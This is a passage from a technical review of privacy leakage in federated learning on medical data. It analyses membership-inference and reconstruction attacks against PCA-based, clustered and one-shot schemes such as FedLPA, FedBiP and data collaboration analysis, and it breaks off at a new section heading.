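*Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (Faes, van den Berg and Amir Haeri, 2026) tested the attack on medical data. The paper's method looks for gene programmes, which are patterns of gene activity that several types of immune cell show together. The main dataset covers 261 blood donors, 162 with lupus and 99 without. For each donor it gives the activity of 1,500 genes in 11 types of blood cell, or 16,500 numbers.

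Each site computes ten principal vectors from its own donors' records, multiplies each vector by its singular value and sends the result once. The coordinator stacks the sites' messages in one table and computes its principal vectors, which are the shared programmes. Each message contains more information than PACFL's, which leaves out the singular values. The method's main programme separated people with lupus from the others with an AUC of 0.958, the same as an analysis of the pooled data.

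Faes and colleagues then split the donors evenly into members and non-members 30 times and ran the residual attack on what the coordinator might see.

| What the coordinator sees | Attack AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Each site's vectors | 0.906 | 0.84–0.96 |
| Only the merged vectors | 0.609 | 0.55–0.68 |
| Each donor's scores on the programmes | 1.000 | – |
| A matrix comparing every pair of donors | 1.000 | – |

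The last row comes from a variant for sites that have measured different cell types in the same donors. The coordinator needs a matrix comparing every pair of donors, from which it can calculate the donors' scores exactly. Faes and colleagues propose doing this step under encryption and releasing only the programmes, which brings the attack AUC back to 0.609.

Small sites leaked the most. The attack AUC on a single site's vectors rose from 0.61 with 130 donors per site to 0.98 with 20. Real sites can be even smaller. In a COVID-19 dataset that Faes and colleagues also analysed, the three collection sites had 61, 45 and 11 donors. They did not run the membership test on this dataset, but the trend suggests that the smallest site's vectors would expose nearly all of its donors.

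The protection seems to come from the number of donors used to compute the vectors, whether they belong to one site or several. The vectors of a single site with 130 donors leaked as much as the merged ones. If half of the 261 donors were members in each split, the merged vectors also came from about 130 donors. Merging therefore helps most when it combines many small sites, and would help less with two large hospitals.

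The merged vectors also preserve traits that patients share. Faes and colleagues trained a classifier on the donors' scores on the released programmes, and it predicted self-reported ancestry with an AUC of 0.81 and sex with an AUC of 0.65. They attribute the ancestry result to the interferon programme, a pattern typical of lupus that varied with ancestry in this cohort. In one of their splits, 78% of the donors with Asian ancestry had lupus, against 51% of the others. Secure aggregation can't prevent this leak because the final result contains the leaked information.

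This attack is less threatening than the membership test, because the attacker needs a person's gene measurements to compute the scores, and anyone who has those can probably predict sex and ancestry from them directly. The more realistic danger is to a site as a whole, since vectors that reflect ancestry could partly reveal the make-up of its patients.

### What the server sees under secure aggregation

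The figure of 0.609 assumes that the coordinator sees only the merged vectors. Faes and colleagues modelled secure aggregation without running a cryptographic protocol, and the assumption is hard to meet in practice. Secure aggregation gives the coordinator the sum of the sites' messages, but the coordinator needs them stacked. Adding the messages directly would scramble the vectors, as it does with PACFL's. If each site instead filled in its own rows of a large table and put zeros in the rest, the sum would be the correct stack, but the coordinator would see every site's message in full.

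The quantity that does add up correctly is the covariance-like matrix D Dᵀ:

D Dᵀ = D₁D₁ᵀ + D₂D₂ᵀ + …

Here D₁ holds the first site's records, D₂ the second's, and so on, with the overall average subtracted. A site can approximate its own matrix from its ten scaled vectors. The coordinator can compute the merged vectors from the sum, but it also sees everything else in the matrix.

This extra information is considerable when sites are small. Faes and colleagues tested federations of up to 32 sites with about eight donors each. A site with eight donors loses no information by keeping only ten vectors, so its matrix is exact. If every site is that small, the coordinator receives the exact matrix for all 261 donors and can compute from it a space of at most 261 dimensions that contains every donor's record. Each record has 16,500 numbers, so the record of someone who isn't a donor would almost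 certainly lie outside that space.

*FPLIER* (Malpetti, Berchtold and colleagues, 2026) measured what a server can do with such a sum. The method also finds patterns of gene activity, and it uses a working secure aggregation protocol, though with simulated clients. In one experiment the clients held three sets of kidney cancer samples (618, 323 and 91), and in another they held four sets of leukaemia and sepsis samples (430, 400, 129 and 83). Each client trained on 90% of its samples and kept 10% as non-members. The server followed the protocol, computed all the principal vectors of the summed matrix and ran the residual attack.

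Whether the attack worked depended on the rank of the data, the number of independent directions the records span. With fewer samples than genes, the rank is about the number of samples, and most strangers fall outside the space the members span. Once there are more samples than genes, the records span every direction, so strangers fall inside that space too. Malpetti and colleagues moved between the two cases by adding public samples or keeping only the most variable genes.

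| Data | Genes | Public samples used | Samples in training | Samples per gene | Attack AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney | 18,113 | None | 927 | 0.05 | Near 1 |
| Kidney | 18,113 | All | 10,211 | 0.56 | Near 1 |
| Kidney | 2,000 | 10% | 1,857 | 0.93 | Near 1 |
| Kidney | 2,000 | 15% | 2,322 | 1.16 | Close to 0.5 |
| Leukaemia and sepsis | 6,574 | 15% | 5,796 | 0.88 | Near 1 |
| Leukaemia and sepsis | 6,574 | 20% | 7,416 | 1.13 | Close to 0.5 |

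Secure aggregation alone therefore protected nobody in the first three rows or the fifth, even though the server never saw any individual client's matrix. Malpetti and colleagues advise consortia to aim for well above one sample per gene. The three hospitals in the X-ray example would fall short of the equivalent for pixels, because they have 10,000 images of 50,176 pixels, or 0.2 images per pixel. Shrinking the images to 32 × 32 pixels would give them almost ten images per pixel, which is enough.

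The public samples protect the clients only if the server can't subtract the samples' exact contribution from the sum. The server distributes these samples and knows which client received which, so each client secretly leaves some of them out of training. Clients that collude with the server can subtract their own matrices, which may bring the remainder back below one sample per gene. Malpetti and colleagues point out that collusion doesn't help if each client alone has enough samples to span every direction, and this was the case in two of their three settings when they used all the public data.

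### Why full rank is not proof of safety

The drop to 0.5 reflects the limits of this particular attack more than the privacy of the matrix. In the *FPLIER* tests, the server uses as many principal vectors as the data's rank. Once the rank equals the number of genes, the vectors span the whole space, so projecting any record onto that space returns it unchanged. The residual is then zero for both members and non-members, and the test can't tell them apart. An attacker who used fewer vectors could still see a difference. Zari and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.9 with 1,000 images of 450 or 784 pixels each, even though there were more images than pixels per image.

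An attacker could also use the whole matrix, with a score that statisticians call leverage:

h(x) = xᵀ (D Dᵀ)⁻¹ x

The leverage scores of the people in the data never exceed 1 and add up to the number of measurements. Suppose three patients have the records (3, 4), (4, 3) and (0, 5). There are more patients than measurements, so every residual is zero. The patients' scores are 0.41, 0.67 and 0.93. A person with the record (5, 0) would score 1.85, so they can't have been in the data.

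With many measurements, the score can also help identify members. If records follow a normal distribution and there are twice as many patients as measurements, members score 0.5 on average and other people about 1. With five times as many patients as measurements, the averages are 0.2 and 0.25. Real gene activity is less regular, which would blur the difference, and Malpetti and colleagues tested only the residual on the summed matrix. Until someone tests stronger attacks, one sample per gene is better treated as a minimum than as a safe level.

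Anyone who receives the finished model can attack it too. Malpetti and colleagues tested an attack that compares how well the released model reconstructs members' and non-members' samples. It was weaker than the server's attack when samples were scarce, but still well above chance. Its AUC generally fell as samples were added, though it stayed almost flat for two of the four leukaemia and sepsis clients. Malpetti and colleagues suggest that each client run the attack on its own training and held-out samples and block the release if the AUC is too high. A hospital could check its principal vectors the same way before sending them, without revealing anything to the server.

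### Attacks on projected records

Some schemes send each patient's coordinates along the principal vectors, which are in effect a shortened version of the patient's record. PACFL keeps the coordinates at the hospital, so attacks on coordinates overstate the risk of sending principal vectors alone.

*Investigating Privacy Leakage in Dimensionality Reduction Methods via Reconstruction Attack* (Lumbut and Ponnoprat, 2024) tests an attack that tries to rebuild 64 × 64-pixel chest X-rays from two coordinates each. The attacker has every patient's coordinates and all the original X-rays except one. It puts a public X-ray in place of the missing one, repeats the dimensionality reduction and records the coordinates. After doing this with 4,000 public X-rays, it trains a neural network to turn coordinates back into an image.

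The X-rays the network reconstructed somewhat resembled the originals but were of poor quality. It did much better on handwritten digits, where its reconstructions from PCA closely resembled the originals. Some of the X-rays' resemblance may come from the network having learned what chests look like, as with the image generators in gradient attacks. Lumbut and Ponnoprat call their attacker unrealistic and use it to find the worst case, but even this attacker did not recover a detailed X-ray from two coordinates per patient.

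Methods with a random element, such as projecting the data onto random directions, resisted the attack better than PCA. This may not help in federated learning, because clients have to use the same random directions for the server to compare their results, and the server would often choose those directions.

*PQFed* (Yue, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses coordinates to find clients with similar data. The server computes 50 principal vectors from 500 public images and sends them to the clients. Each client returns 50 coordinates for each of its records, with Laplace noise added. The server clusters the records and compares how each client's records are spread among the clusters. Choosing partners this way can improve accuracy. On small photographs, a client that trained alone reached 46.67% accuracy. Training with four clients that had similar data raised this to 72.33%, while training with four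 that had dissimilar data raised it only to 51.67%.

In Yue and colleagues' membership test, the server has a person's exact coordinates and measures the distance to the nearest noisy record. They set the threshold to wrongly flag 5% of non-members, so guessing would find 5% of members. The test found 7–8% of members when ε was 1 or less, about 20% at ε = 10 and all of them at ε = 100. The noise also hides the differences between clients that the server needs to group them. On the photographs, the measured distance between the target client and the most dissimilar client fell from 1.16 without noise to 0.93 at ε = 10 and 0.28 at ε = 1.

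Yue and colleagues favour ε = 10, where the groups hardly change. But they add noise to each of the 50 coordinates separately, with ε = 10 for each, so the privacy losses add up to ε = 500 for a whole record, which guarantees almost nothing. The only remaining evidence of protection is the test result of 20%, and a test that weighed each coordinate by its noise might find more members.

### What the groups reveal

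The server ends up with a list of which hospitals are alike, whatever message the clients send. If it groups two hospitals with hospital C, which treats many tuberculosis patients, its operator has reason to think that the other two do as well. The inference is uncertain because hospitals may also be alike in using the same make of scanner. Hospitals in the group can make the same guess if they learn who the other members are.

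Each group's model also combines data from fewer patients than a single model for the whole federation would. If twelve hospitals with 100 records each train one model, the idealised calculation for model updates gives a similarity of 0.029 between the combined update and a member's gradient. In a group of three, the similarity doubles to 0.058. The effect may be greater for patients with rare conditions, because a small group has few records similar to theirs. In a group of two, averaging doesn't hide either hospital's update from the other, and a hospital alone in its group gets no protection from averaging.

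Grouping can also rule out secure aggregation, since a server that clusters clients needs each client's gradients, as Isaksson and colleagues point out. With the one-shot clustering of Zuziak and colleagues, the hospitals could use secure aggregation within each group once the groups exist, but by then the server would have seen each hospital's early updates. These include the updates from a nearly untrained model, on which label inference works best.

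IFCA, in which clients choose their own groups, is easier to combine with secure aggregation. A hospital could send its update for the chosen model and zeros for the others, and the server would receive one sum per model without learning which hospitals chose it. If few hospitals chose the same model, its sum would still combine only a few updates.

When clients change groups, secure aggregation can fail to hide a single client's contribution, even if the protocol works perfectly. Suppose hospitals A, B and C send the sum of their covariance-like matrices. B then moves to another group, and A and C send their sum again. If no patients have joined or left, subtracting the second sum from the first gives exactly B's matrix. Model updates change from round to round, so the same subtraction gives only a rough estimate of B's update, but that may be enough for an attacker. *Client-specific Property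 Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) found that secure aggregation often fails to stop an attacker from linking confidential information to a particular client, even if the attacker follows the protocol and only observes.

### Inferring traits from a group's training

Property inference works even if a hospital sends no summary of its data. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) describes the standard attack, which Melis and colleagues devised. The attacker needs its own records, labelled for the trait of interest, such as the patient's sex. In each round it computes one set of gradients from records with the trait and another from records without it. Once it has enough examples, it trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart and applies it to the real updates. In an active version, a dishonest client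 trains its copy of the model to predict the trait as well as the diagnosis, which makes the shared model more likely to separate patients by that trait.

Clustering could make this attack easier. In a federation of twelve hospitals, a trait common at three of them has only a modest influence on the combined update. If clustering groups those three together because of that trait, it dominates their group's update, and averaging within the group does little to hide it. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2023) studied this attack on clustered training in *Exploring Clustered Federated Learning's Vulnerability against Property Inference Attack*, and warn that clustering, which repairs the accuracy lost to non-IID data, may itself leak private information. In *The Client-Level GAN-Based Data Reconstruction Attack and Defense in Clustered Federated Learning*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2024) used an image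 generator in a reconstruction attack on individual clients.

Researchers have proposed defences for clustered training. In one version of IFCA, clients choose a group model by considering both how well it fits their data and how exposed it is to membership tests. Another design mixes the clients' updates so that the server can't tell which group a client belongs to. This would hide which hospitals resemble each other, but each finished group model would still reflect the patients its hospitals have in common. Setting a minimum group size is simpler, but a federation of three hospitals could then form only one group.

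## What one-shot schemes send

Clustered training still takes many rounds after the groups have formed, and each round gives the server another update to attack. One-shot federated learning avoids these repeated updates, but its single message has to contain everything the server needs to build a good model. The survey by Liu and colleagues sorts one-shot methods by technique and concludes that all of them, in any combination, can ensure privacy. Sorting them by message is less reassuring, because some messages are much closer to patients' records than a model update is.

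| Message | What the server holds afterwards | What it exposes most easily |
|---|---|---|
| Finished model | Each hospital's model, usually separately | Label mix, membership, typical images of each diagnosis |
| Finished model with layer statistics | The model, and averages over the hospital's records | The same, and the hospital's principal vectors |
| Generator, or synthetic or encoded images | A source of images like the hospital's, often with labels | Label counts, membership, near-copies of rare cases |
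| Feature statistics for each diagnosis | Average features per diagnosis | Label mix, features of patients with rare diagnoses |
| Transformed records | One row per patient, with the diagnosis | Exact label counts, and whole records if the transformation leaks |

### Finished models

A server that has an ensemble of the hospitals' finished models can distil it into one model without public data by making its own images. In the usual procedure, as Amato and colleagues describe it, the server trains a generator to turn random noise into images that the ensemble assigns to a chosen class. It then trains a new model to match the ensemble's predictions on those images.

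An attacker could use the same procedure, because a server that follows the protocol ends up with typical images of each diagnosis, made only from the hospitals' models. Liu and colleagues write in their survey that distillation protects privacy better than uploading parameters, but this holds only if the hospitals distil before uploading. In schemes such as DENSE, the server distils after it has received every hospital's model.

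Finished models are also vulnerable to the label and membership attacks described earlier. Long local training encourages overfitting, which makes membership easier to detect. Secure aggregation doesn't help, because an ensemble needs each model separately.

### FedLPA: a model with statistics for each layer

Averaging the weights of finished models works badly partly because it ignores how strongly each hospital's data determine each weight. If hospital A arrives at a weight of 0.2 with a certainty of 1, and hospital C at 0.8 with a certainty of 3, the plain average is 0.5, but weighting by certainty gives (1 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.8)/4 = 0.65. *FedLPA* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to whole layers.

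The certainty of a layer's weights is a matrix, F, which is usually too large to send. FedLPA approximates it with two smaller matrices:

F ≈ A ⊗ B, where A = average of a aᵀ and B = average of g gᵀ

Here a is the layer's input for one record, with a 1 appended, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of A by the whole of B. For every layer, each hospital sends A and B along with its weights, about twice as much data in total as the weights alone. On clothing images split very unevenly among ten clients (α = 0.1), FedLPA reached 55% accuracy, compared with 31% for one round of FedAvg.

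In the first layer of a fully connected network, a is the patient's record. If a hospital has one patient, with the measurements (3, 4), the last column of A is (3, 4, 1), so the server can read off the record. With two patients, (3, 4) and (4, 3), the last column gives the average of each measurement, 3.5, and the diagonal gives the average square, 12.5. Each measurement must therefore be 3 for one patient and 4 for the other. The entry for the average product of the two measurements is 12, which fits (3, 4) and (4, 3) but not (3, 3) and (4, 4).

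The FedLPA paper acknowledges that the matrices expose patients' records when there are only one or two patients. For three or more, it argues that the server generally can't reconstruct the records, and that FedLPA is about as private as FedAvg. It describes the extra information as averages, average squares and average squared gradients. But A also contains the average product of every pair of measurements. Without its last row and column, A is D Dᵀ divided by the number of patients (plus a small multiple of the identity matrix, which doesn't change the principal vectors). The server can therefore compute all the principal vectors, including those PACFL would have sent. Malpetti and colleagues attacked a sum of such matrices and identified members almost perfectly when there were fewer records than measurements. Convolutional networks are less exposed, because their first A averages over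 small patches of each image.

The paper compares FedLPA and FedAvg by running the *iDLG* attack on 500 single images. The median reconstruction error was 1.39 for FedLPA and 1.56 for FedAvg, and neither method was consistently safer. As described, the attack uses the model but not A and B, so it doesn't measure leakage from the information that FedLPA adds.

FedLPA is also meant to avoid exposing label distributions, but the paper's own plots cast doubt on this. In a test on handwritten digits, one client had 5,349 fives among its 5,558 images, and its model could mainly separate fives from the rest. The paper suggests that a server would find the label mix hard to infer from such models, but a server with some labelled digits could make the same plots.

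Adding noise at ε = 3 lowered accuracy only slightly, from 73.3% to 72.2%, with moderately uneven clients (α = 0.5). However, Liu and colleagues chose the amount of noise from the range of the normalised data. That range doesn't limit how far one record can move the trained weights, so the stated ε is not an established privacy guarantee.

### FedBiCross: grouping hospitals by their models' predictions

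Ensembles suffer when hospitals differ. If one hospital's model gives an image a 90% chance of showing tuberculosis and another's gives it 10%, the average of 50% teaches the new model very little. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FedBiCross*, address this for medical images by grouping the hospitals first, using only the models they have already uploaded:

1. The server creates 256 images of random noise and records each model's predictions for them.
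2. It groups hospitals with similar predictions by k-means. It tries every number of groups from two to one fewer than the number of hospitals, and keeps the number that gives the highest silhouette score. This score is high when hospitals are close to their own group and far from the next nearest.
3. For each group, it makes synthetic images by a method called DeepInversion. Starting from noise, it adjusts an image over 500 steps until the group's models assign it to a chosen diagnosis. The method also keeps the image smooth and matches the averages stored in the models' batch normalisation layers.
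4. It trains one model per group on the synthetic images of all the groups, and learns how much weight each group's images should have.
5. Each hospital fine-tunes its group's model on its own patients.

Xia and colleagues object that PACFL requires an extra message computed from the data, which raises the privacy risk. Their grouping was about as accurate as PACFL's without it. But the server still receives a full model from every hospital, and the grouping works only because those models reveal something about the patients. A model's predictions on noise roughly indicate its hospital's label mix, much as predictions on public images do in Shi, Ouyang and Wang's attack on federated distillation.

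The groups can also be very small. With blood-cell images split very unevenly among five clients, the procedure chose four groups, so three clients were each alone in a group. For each of those three, the server made synthetic images from that client's model alone and its batch normalisation averages, the statistics that Hatamizadeh and colleagues used to attack chest X-rays. The synthetic images show recognisable medical features, such as cell boundaries and the layers of the retina. Xia and colleagues treat this as a sign of quality and didn't test whether any image resembles a particular patient's.

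### Generators and synthetic images

In some schemes, the hospitals train the image generator or make the images themselves. In FedCVAE, each client trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and rebuilds them, and uploads the decoder, the half that rebuilds them, with its label distribution. In DOSFL and FedD3, each client condenses its dataset into a few artificial images and uploads those. The decoder is arguably more revealing than the condensed images, because the server can use it to generate any number of images. In both cases, if a hospital has only three patients with a disease, the images for that disease are based on only three scans.

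Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FedBiP*, avoid training a generator on scarce data. They use Stable Diffusion, a public image generator that turns noise into pictures, and send what it needs to imitate each client. The client encodes each image xᵢ as a shorter list of numbers, the latent zᵢ. It mixes this with the latent of another image of the same class and adds noise at the generator's highest level:

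zᵢ(T) = √α_T · (γ zᵢ + (1 − γ) zⱼ) + √(1 − α_T) · noise

The mixing share γ is usually near 0.5, and α_T is the small part of the signal that remains at the last noise step, T. The client also learns vectors that describe its general image style and each class. It uploads these vectors with one noisy latent and one label for every training image. The server then runs the generator on the latents and trains a classifier on the resulting images.

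Clients send one label per image, so the server learns the exact label counts. How much the latents reveal is harder to judge. Chen and colleagues show that their values follow almost the same bell curve as pure noise, but a histogram can't show whether a latent still matches a particular scan. Suppose 5% of the signal's amplitude survives, half of it from the patient's own scan, and each latent has 16,384 entries of typical size 1. A server that already holds the scan can encode it and compare it with the latent. Most of the noise cancels over so many entries, so the match would score about 0.05 × 0.5 × √16,384 = 3.2 standard deviations higher than an unrelated image. Other scans of the same body part would also match to some extent, which makes the test harder.

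The FedBiP paper tested membership inference on the final classifier, which leaked less than a model trained by FedAvg, but not on the latents, which the server also has. Mixing gives little protection for rare diseases, since a hospital with two cases would send two mixtures of the same two scans, and a hospital with one case has no second scan to mix.

### Averages for each diagnosis

In FedPFT, a large public model turns each image into a list of features. The client fits Gaussian mixtures to these features and sends the mixtures' averages, spreads and weights. The server draws artificial features from the mixtures and trains a classifier on them. Prototype methods are simpler and use only one or a few typical feature lists per class.

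Class averages of features are small messages, and an average over 2,400 pneumonia patients reveals little about any one of them. But if a hospital has only one patient with a rare disease, the average for that disease is that patient's own features. Because the model that computes the features is public, anyone who sees them can search for an image that produces the same ones. One advantage of class averages over finished models is that hospitals can send sums and counts through secure aggregation when the server needs only a shared average for each class.

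Some one-shot schemes cluster patients rather than hospitals. *Federated One-Shot Ensemble Clustering* (Duan, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) identified subgroups of people with rheumatoid arthritis across two health systems. The sites exchange only fitted model parameters and class labels, in one round. If the fitted model is a Gaussian mixture, those parameters include the average of the patient data in each subgroup, which again is safe to share only when the subgroups are large.

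### Data collaboration analysis

In data collaboration analysis, each hospital sends a shortened version of every patient's record. Imakura and Sakurai (2019), in *Data collaboration analysis for distributed datasets*, reasoned that institutions could share such records relatively easily because the new features have no physical meaning. Each hospital shortens its records in its own secret way, so the server (called the analyst in these papers) makes them comparable using anchor data, a set of public or made-up records that every hospital also transforms.

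With one row per patient, write Xᵢ for hospital i's records and fᵢ for its private reduction, for example PCA fitted to its own patients. The method has six steps:

1. The hospitals agree on the anchor data, Xᵃ.
2. Each hospital computes its intermediate representation, fᵢ(Xᵢ), and the transformed anchors, fᵢ(Xᵃ).
3. It sends both to the server, with its patients' labels.
4. The server places all the transformed anchors side by side and computes their SVD. The leading left singular vectors, U₁, serve as the common target.
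5. For each hospital, the server finds the matrix Gᵢ that brings fᵢ(Xᵃ) Gᵢ as close as possible to U₁, and multiplies that hospital's patient rows by Gᵢ.
6. It trains one model on all the aligned rows and returns the model and Gᵢ to each hospital.

Suppose hospital A replaces each record (x₁, x₂) with x₁ + x₂, and hospital B replaces it with −2(x₁ + x₂). For the anchors (1, 0) and (0, 2), A sends 1 and 2, and B sends −2 and −4. The SVD gives the target (0.447, 0.894), so G is 0.447 for A and −0.224 for B. A patient with the record (3, 4) appears as 7 at A and as −14 at B, but after alignment both become 3.13.

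The alignment is exact here because both hospitals kept the same direction of the data. Imakura, Bogdanova and colleagues (2021) prove in *Accuracy and Privacy Evaluations of Collaborative Data Analysis* that the result then equals that of pooling the reduced records. When each hospital fits its own PCA, the directions differ somewhat, and the alignment is approximate. In the paper's test with ten clients, each holding 100 handwritten digits, data collaboration reached 92.8% accuracy, compared with 93.6% for pooled data and 75.5% for a client working alone.

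### What depends on secrecy

The privacy argument is that no one has both the inputs and the outputs of another institution's transformation. In the 2021 protocol, the hospitals share the anchors among themselves, and the server receives only the transformed anchors. *Interpretable collaborative data analysis on distributed data* (2020) describes the same arrangement and assumes that the server colludes with no one. The protection in *FedDCL* (2024) also depends on each institution keeping its own function secret.

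| | Anchor data | Transformed anchors | Transformed patient records and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Yes | Its own | Its own |
| Server | No | Everyone's | Everyone's |
| Server with one hospital's help | Yes | Everyone's | Everyone's |

An attacker can work out a secret linear reduction with ordinary algebra. Suppose a hospital has the patients (3, 4) and (4, 3). PCA subtracts their average, (3.5, 3.5), and keeps one coordinate, 0.71 × (x₁ − x₂), so the patients become −0.71 and 0.71. An attacker who knows that the anchors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2) became 0, 0.71 and −1.41 can solve for the formula and use it to convert −0.71 back to x₁ − x₂ = −1. If the attacker also knows that the two measurements add up to 7 on average, they can reconstruct the record as (3, 4). The reconstruction is exact because these two patients differ only in the direction that PCA kept.

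One dishonest hospital is enough to expose all the others, because they all use the same anchors. A hospital that also acts as the server has both the anchors and their transformed versions, as would an eavesdropper on unencrypted connections. The anchors may not even be secret, because the papers allow public data, which the server's operator can download. The original 2019 algorithm starts by centralising the anchor data, which would give the server everything it needs.

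Imakura and colleagues accept that collusion reveals the function, and rely on the reduction as a second layer of protection. They measure this protection by the distance between a reconstructed record and the original, relative to the original's size. (They call the smallest such error ε, but it is unrelated to the ε of differential privacy, and a larger value here means more protection.) They reduced digit images from 784 pixels to 25 numbers and gave the attacker the PCA matrix and the average image. The best reconstruction had an error of 0.0007%.

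They then removed the most exposed images before training:

| Images removed if the error is below | Images left per client (of 100) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | 100 | 92.8% |
| 1% | 97.5 | 92.8% |
| 10% | 76.9 | 91.7% |
| 20% | 56.4 | 90.3% |
| 50% | 16.0 | 81.4% |

The attacker could rebuild about 23% of the images to within 10%, even though the reduction had discarded 97% of the dimensions. Removing images reduces accuracy only slightly at first, but a hospital would have to attack its own records to learn which patients to leave out.

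Imakura and colleagues note that membership inference becomes feasible once the transformation function leaks. It is then trivial, because the attacker can transform a person's record and look for the same row in the hospital's upload. The label beside that row is the person's diagnosis.

Even without the anchors, a server could learn about the records in other ways. PCA without rescaling preserves the distances between records, except for the part that lies in the dropped components. The rows −0.71 and 0.71 are 1.41 apart, the same as the original patients. A server that holds some patients' raw records from another source could match them to rows by their distances and then use the matched pairs as anchors. With public data from a similar population, it could also estimate the hospital's principal vectors by running PCA on that data.

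The hospitals could also learn about each other. Imakura and colleagues argue that a hospital's records are safe if at least one other hospital stays honest, but may be recoverable if all the others collude. In a federation of two, a single curious hospital may therefore be able to recover the other's records.

The anchors themselves may carry patient data. Random anchors work, but *Another Use of SMOTE for Interpretable Data Collaboration Analysis* (2022) makes more realistic ones from the hospitals' own records, and its abstract claims this doesn't increase the risk of leakage. SMOTE is a standard method that creates an artificial record at a random point on the line between two similar real ones. *SMOTE and Mirrors* (2025) shows that an attacker can recover real records from standard SMOTE output by finding where these lines cross, with no false recoveries and, at realistic class imbalances,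 almost none missed. For example, the line between (3, 4) and (4, 3) crosses the line between (3, 4) and (0, 5) at (3, 4), which is a real record. When records contain many measurements, lines that don't share a real record almost never cross, so a crossing reveals one. The attack was tested on standard SMOTE, not on the extension used to make anchors, so the risk to anchors is unproven. Any leak would be to the other hospitals, which receive the anchors.

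### Tests of re-identification and added noise

*Non-readily identifiable data collaboration analysis for multiple datasets including personal information* (2022) checks whether anyone could match the shared rows to the raw data. In a small demonstration with three columns, each shared column had a correlation below 0.4 with every original feature, and the paper concludes that the columns can't serve as a key for matching rows.

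This is weak evidence because the test checks each column separately. If a transformation evenly mixes a record's ten unrelated features, all with equal variance, into ten new columns, each column has a correlation of only 1/√10, or 0.32, with each feature. Every column would pass the test, but the ten together still determine the record exactly.

Adding noise would give firmer protection. Chen and Omote (2021) combined the reduction with noise to resist re-identification, and Yamashiro and colleagues (2024) worked on applying differential privacy to data collaboration. The noise has to hide a whole row, and the privacy losses add up over its columns, as in *PQFed*, so keeping fewer columns would allow less noise for the same guarantee.

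### DC-CFL: clustering and training in one round

*Single-Round Clustered Federated Learning via Data Collaboration Analysis for Non-IID Data* (Sugawara, Kawamata and colleagues, 2026) adds clustering to this method. It is intended for hospitals that keep patient data on servers cut off from outside networks, where every extra round is a burden. The hospitals send the same message as in data collaboration analysis. The server counts each hospital's labels and groups the hospitals by the total variation distance between their label distributions. It then aligns the records and trains a model separately for each group.

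Suppose the shares of pneumonia, tuberculosis and neither are 70%, 5% and 25% at hospital A, 50%, 10% and 40% at B, and 20%, 40% and 40% at C. The distances are 0.20 between A and B, 0.30 between B and C, and 0.50 between A and C. With a threshold of 0.4, A and B form a group. C stays alone because DC-CFL uses complete linkage, which measures the distance between groups by their most distant members, here A and C. Sugawara and colleagues prefer this cautious rule because a one-shot scheme can't correct a bad grouping later.

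The grouping needs only one histogram per hospital, and a hospital could add noise to it with little downside. But the training needs a label for every row, so the server still gets the exact counts, as well as each patient's diagnosis beside their transformed record. Small groups also weaken the protection between hospitals, because each group's alignment and model depend only on its own members.

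In the experiments, the reduction hid almost nothing. The clients used PCA and dropped only one dimension, keeping 53 of 54 for forest cover types (the covertype dataset), 15 of 16 for dry beans and 31 of 32 for hand gestures. PCA drops the direction in which the records vary least, so an attacker who has the anchors and their images can rebuild the records almost exactly. For covertype, the reduction may have removed nothing. In the dataset's standard form, 44 of the 54 features are yes-or-no columns, four for wilderness area and 40 for soil type, and every record has exactly one "yes" in each set. The records therefore vary in at most 52 directions, and 53 dimensions cover them all. The clients also used 1,000 anchors, far more than an attacker needs to solve for a map of 54 features.

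Sugawara and colleagues state that DC-CFL offers no formal privacy guarantee, such as differential privacy. They assume that the server is honest but curious and that the rules permit hospitals to share intermediate representations and labels. They didn't attack the scheme or use the versions with noise, and they leave the privacy–accuracy trade-off and ways to avoid sharing individual labels to future work.

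The accuracy results come from 100 clients with uneven class distributions. FedClust, the main competing method, groups clients once by their model weights and then trains in rounds. In the table, it trains for five rounds of ten epochs to match the 50 epochs of the other methods.

| Data | Classes per client | Local training | Data collaboration without groups | FedClust | DC-CFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
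| Forest cover | 2 | 0.896 | 0.775 | 0.904 | 0.938 |
| Forest cover | 3 | 0.761 | 0.761 | 0.764 | 0.839 |
| Forest cover | Uneven mix (α = 0.1) | 0.852 | 0.774 | 0.847 | 0.862 |
| Dry beans | 2 | 0.981 | 0.916 | 0.972 | 0.986 |
| Hand gestures | 3 | 0.530 | 0.525 | 0.534 | 0.616 |
| Hand gestures | Uneven mix (α = 0.1) | 0.820 | 0.518 | 0.823 | 0.826 |

Grouping clearly improves data collaboration. But in two of these rows, DC-CFL beats a client training alone by less than one percentage point, a small gain for uploading nearly complete records. In the tests with two or three classes per client, FedClust needed between 15 and 33 rounds to match DC-CFL, a modest number for hospitals with a permanent connection.

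None of the three datasets is medical, and all have at most 54 features. Sugawara and colleagues report no results for stronger reductions, so DC-CFL's accuracy at a setting that would hide patients' records is unknown.

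## Does a single round leak less?

Papers on one-shot training often count its single round as a gain in privacy. Amato and colleagues write that it significantly reduces the risk of leakage, and the FedLPA paper by Liu and colleagues adds that fewer rounds give eavesdroppers fewer opportunities. The survey by Liu and colleagues is more careful. It expects stronger security only "potentially", and only when hospitals combine the single round with other privacy methods. The fullest version of the argument comes from Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü (2026), in *HE-OFT*, which describes a one-shot scheme that encrypts every upload. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

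1. Every upload gives an attacker another chance to learn about the patients.
2. An attacker learns more by combining several uploads from the same hospital.
3. The upload in a one-shot scheme reveals no more than one upload from a longer run.
4. The hospital sends nothing else.
5. Therefore one-shot training leaks less.

Repeated uploads help attackers, but a one-shot upload is usually a fully trained model, which can reveal more than an early update from a longer run. Many one-shot schemes also send extra information, such as FedLPA's matrices, FedBiP's latents or the transformed records of data collaboration analysis. For these schemes, the number of rounds is a poor guide to leakage. The argument that fewer rounds leak less doesn't apply to one-shot clustering, where training still takes many rounds.

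### What attackers gain from several rounds

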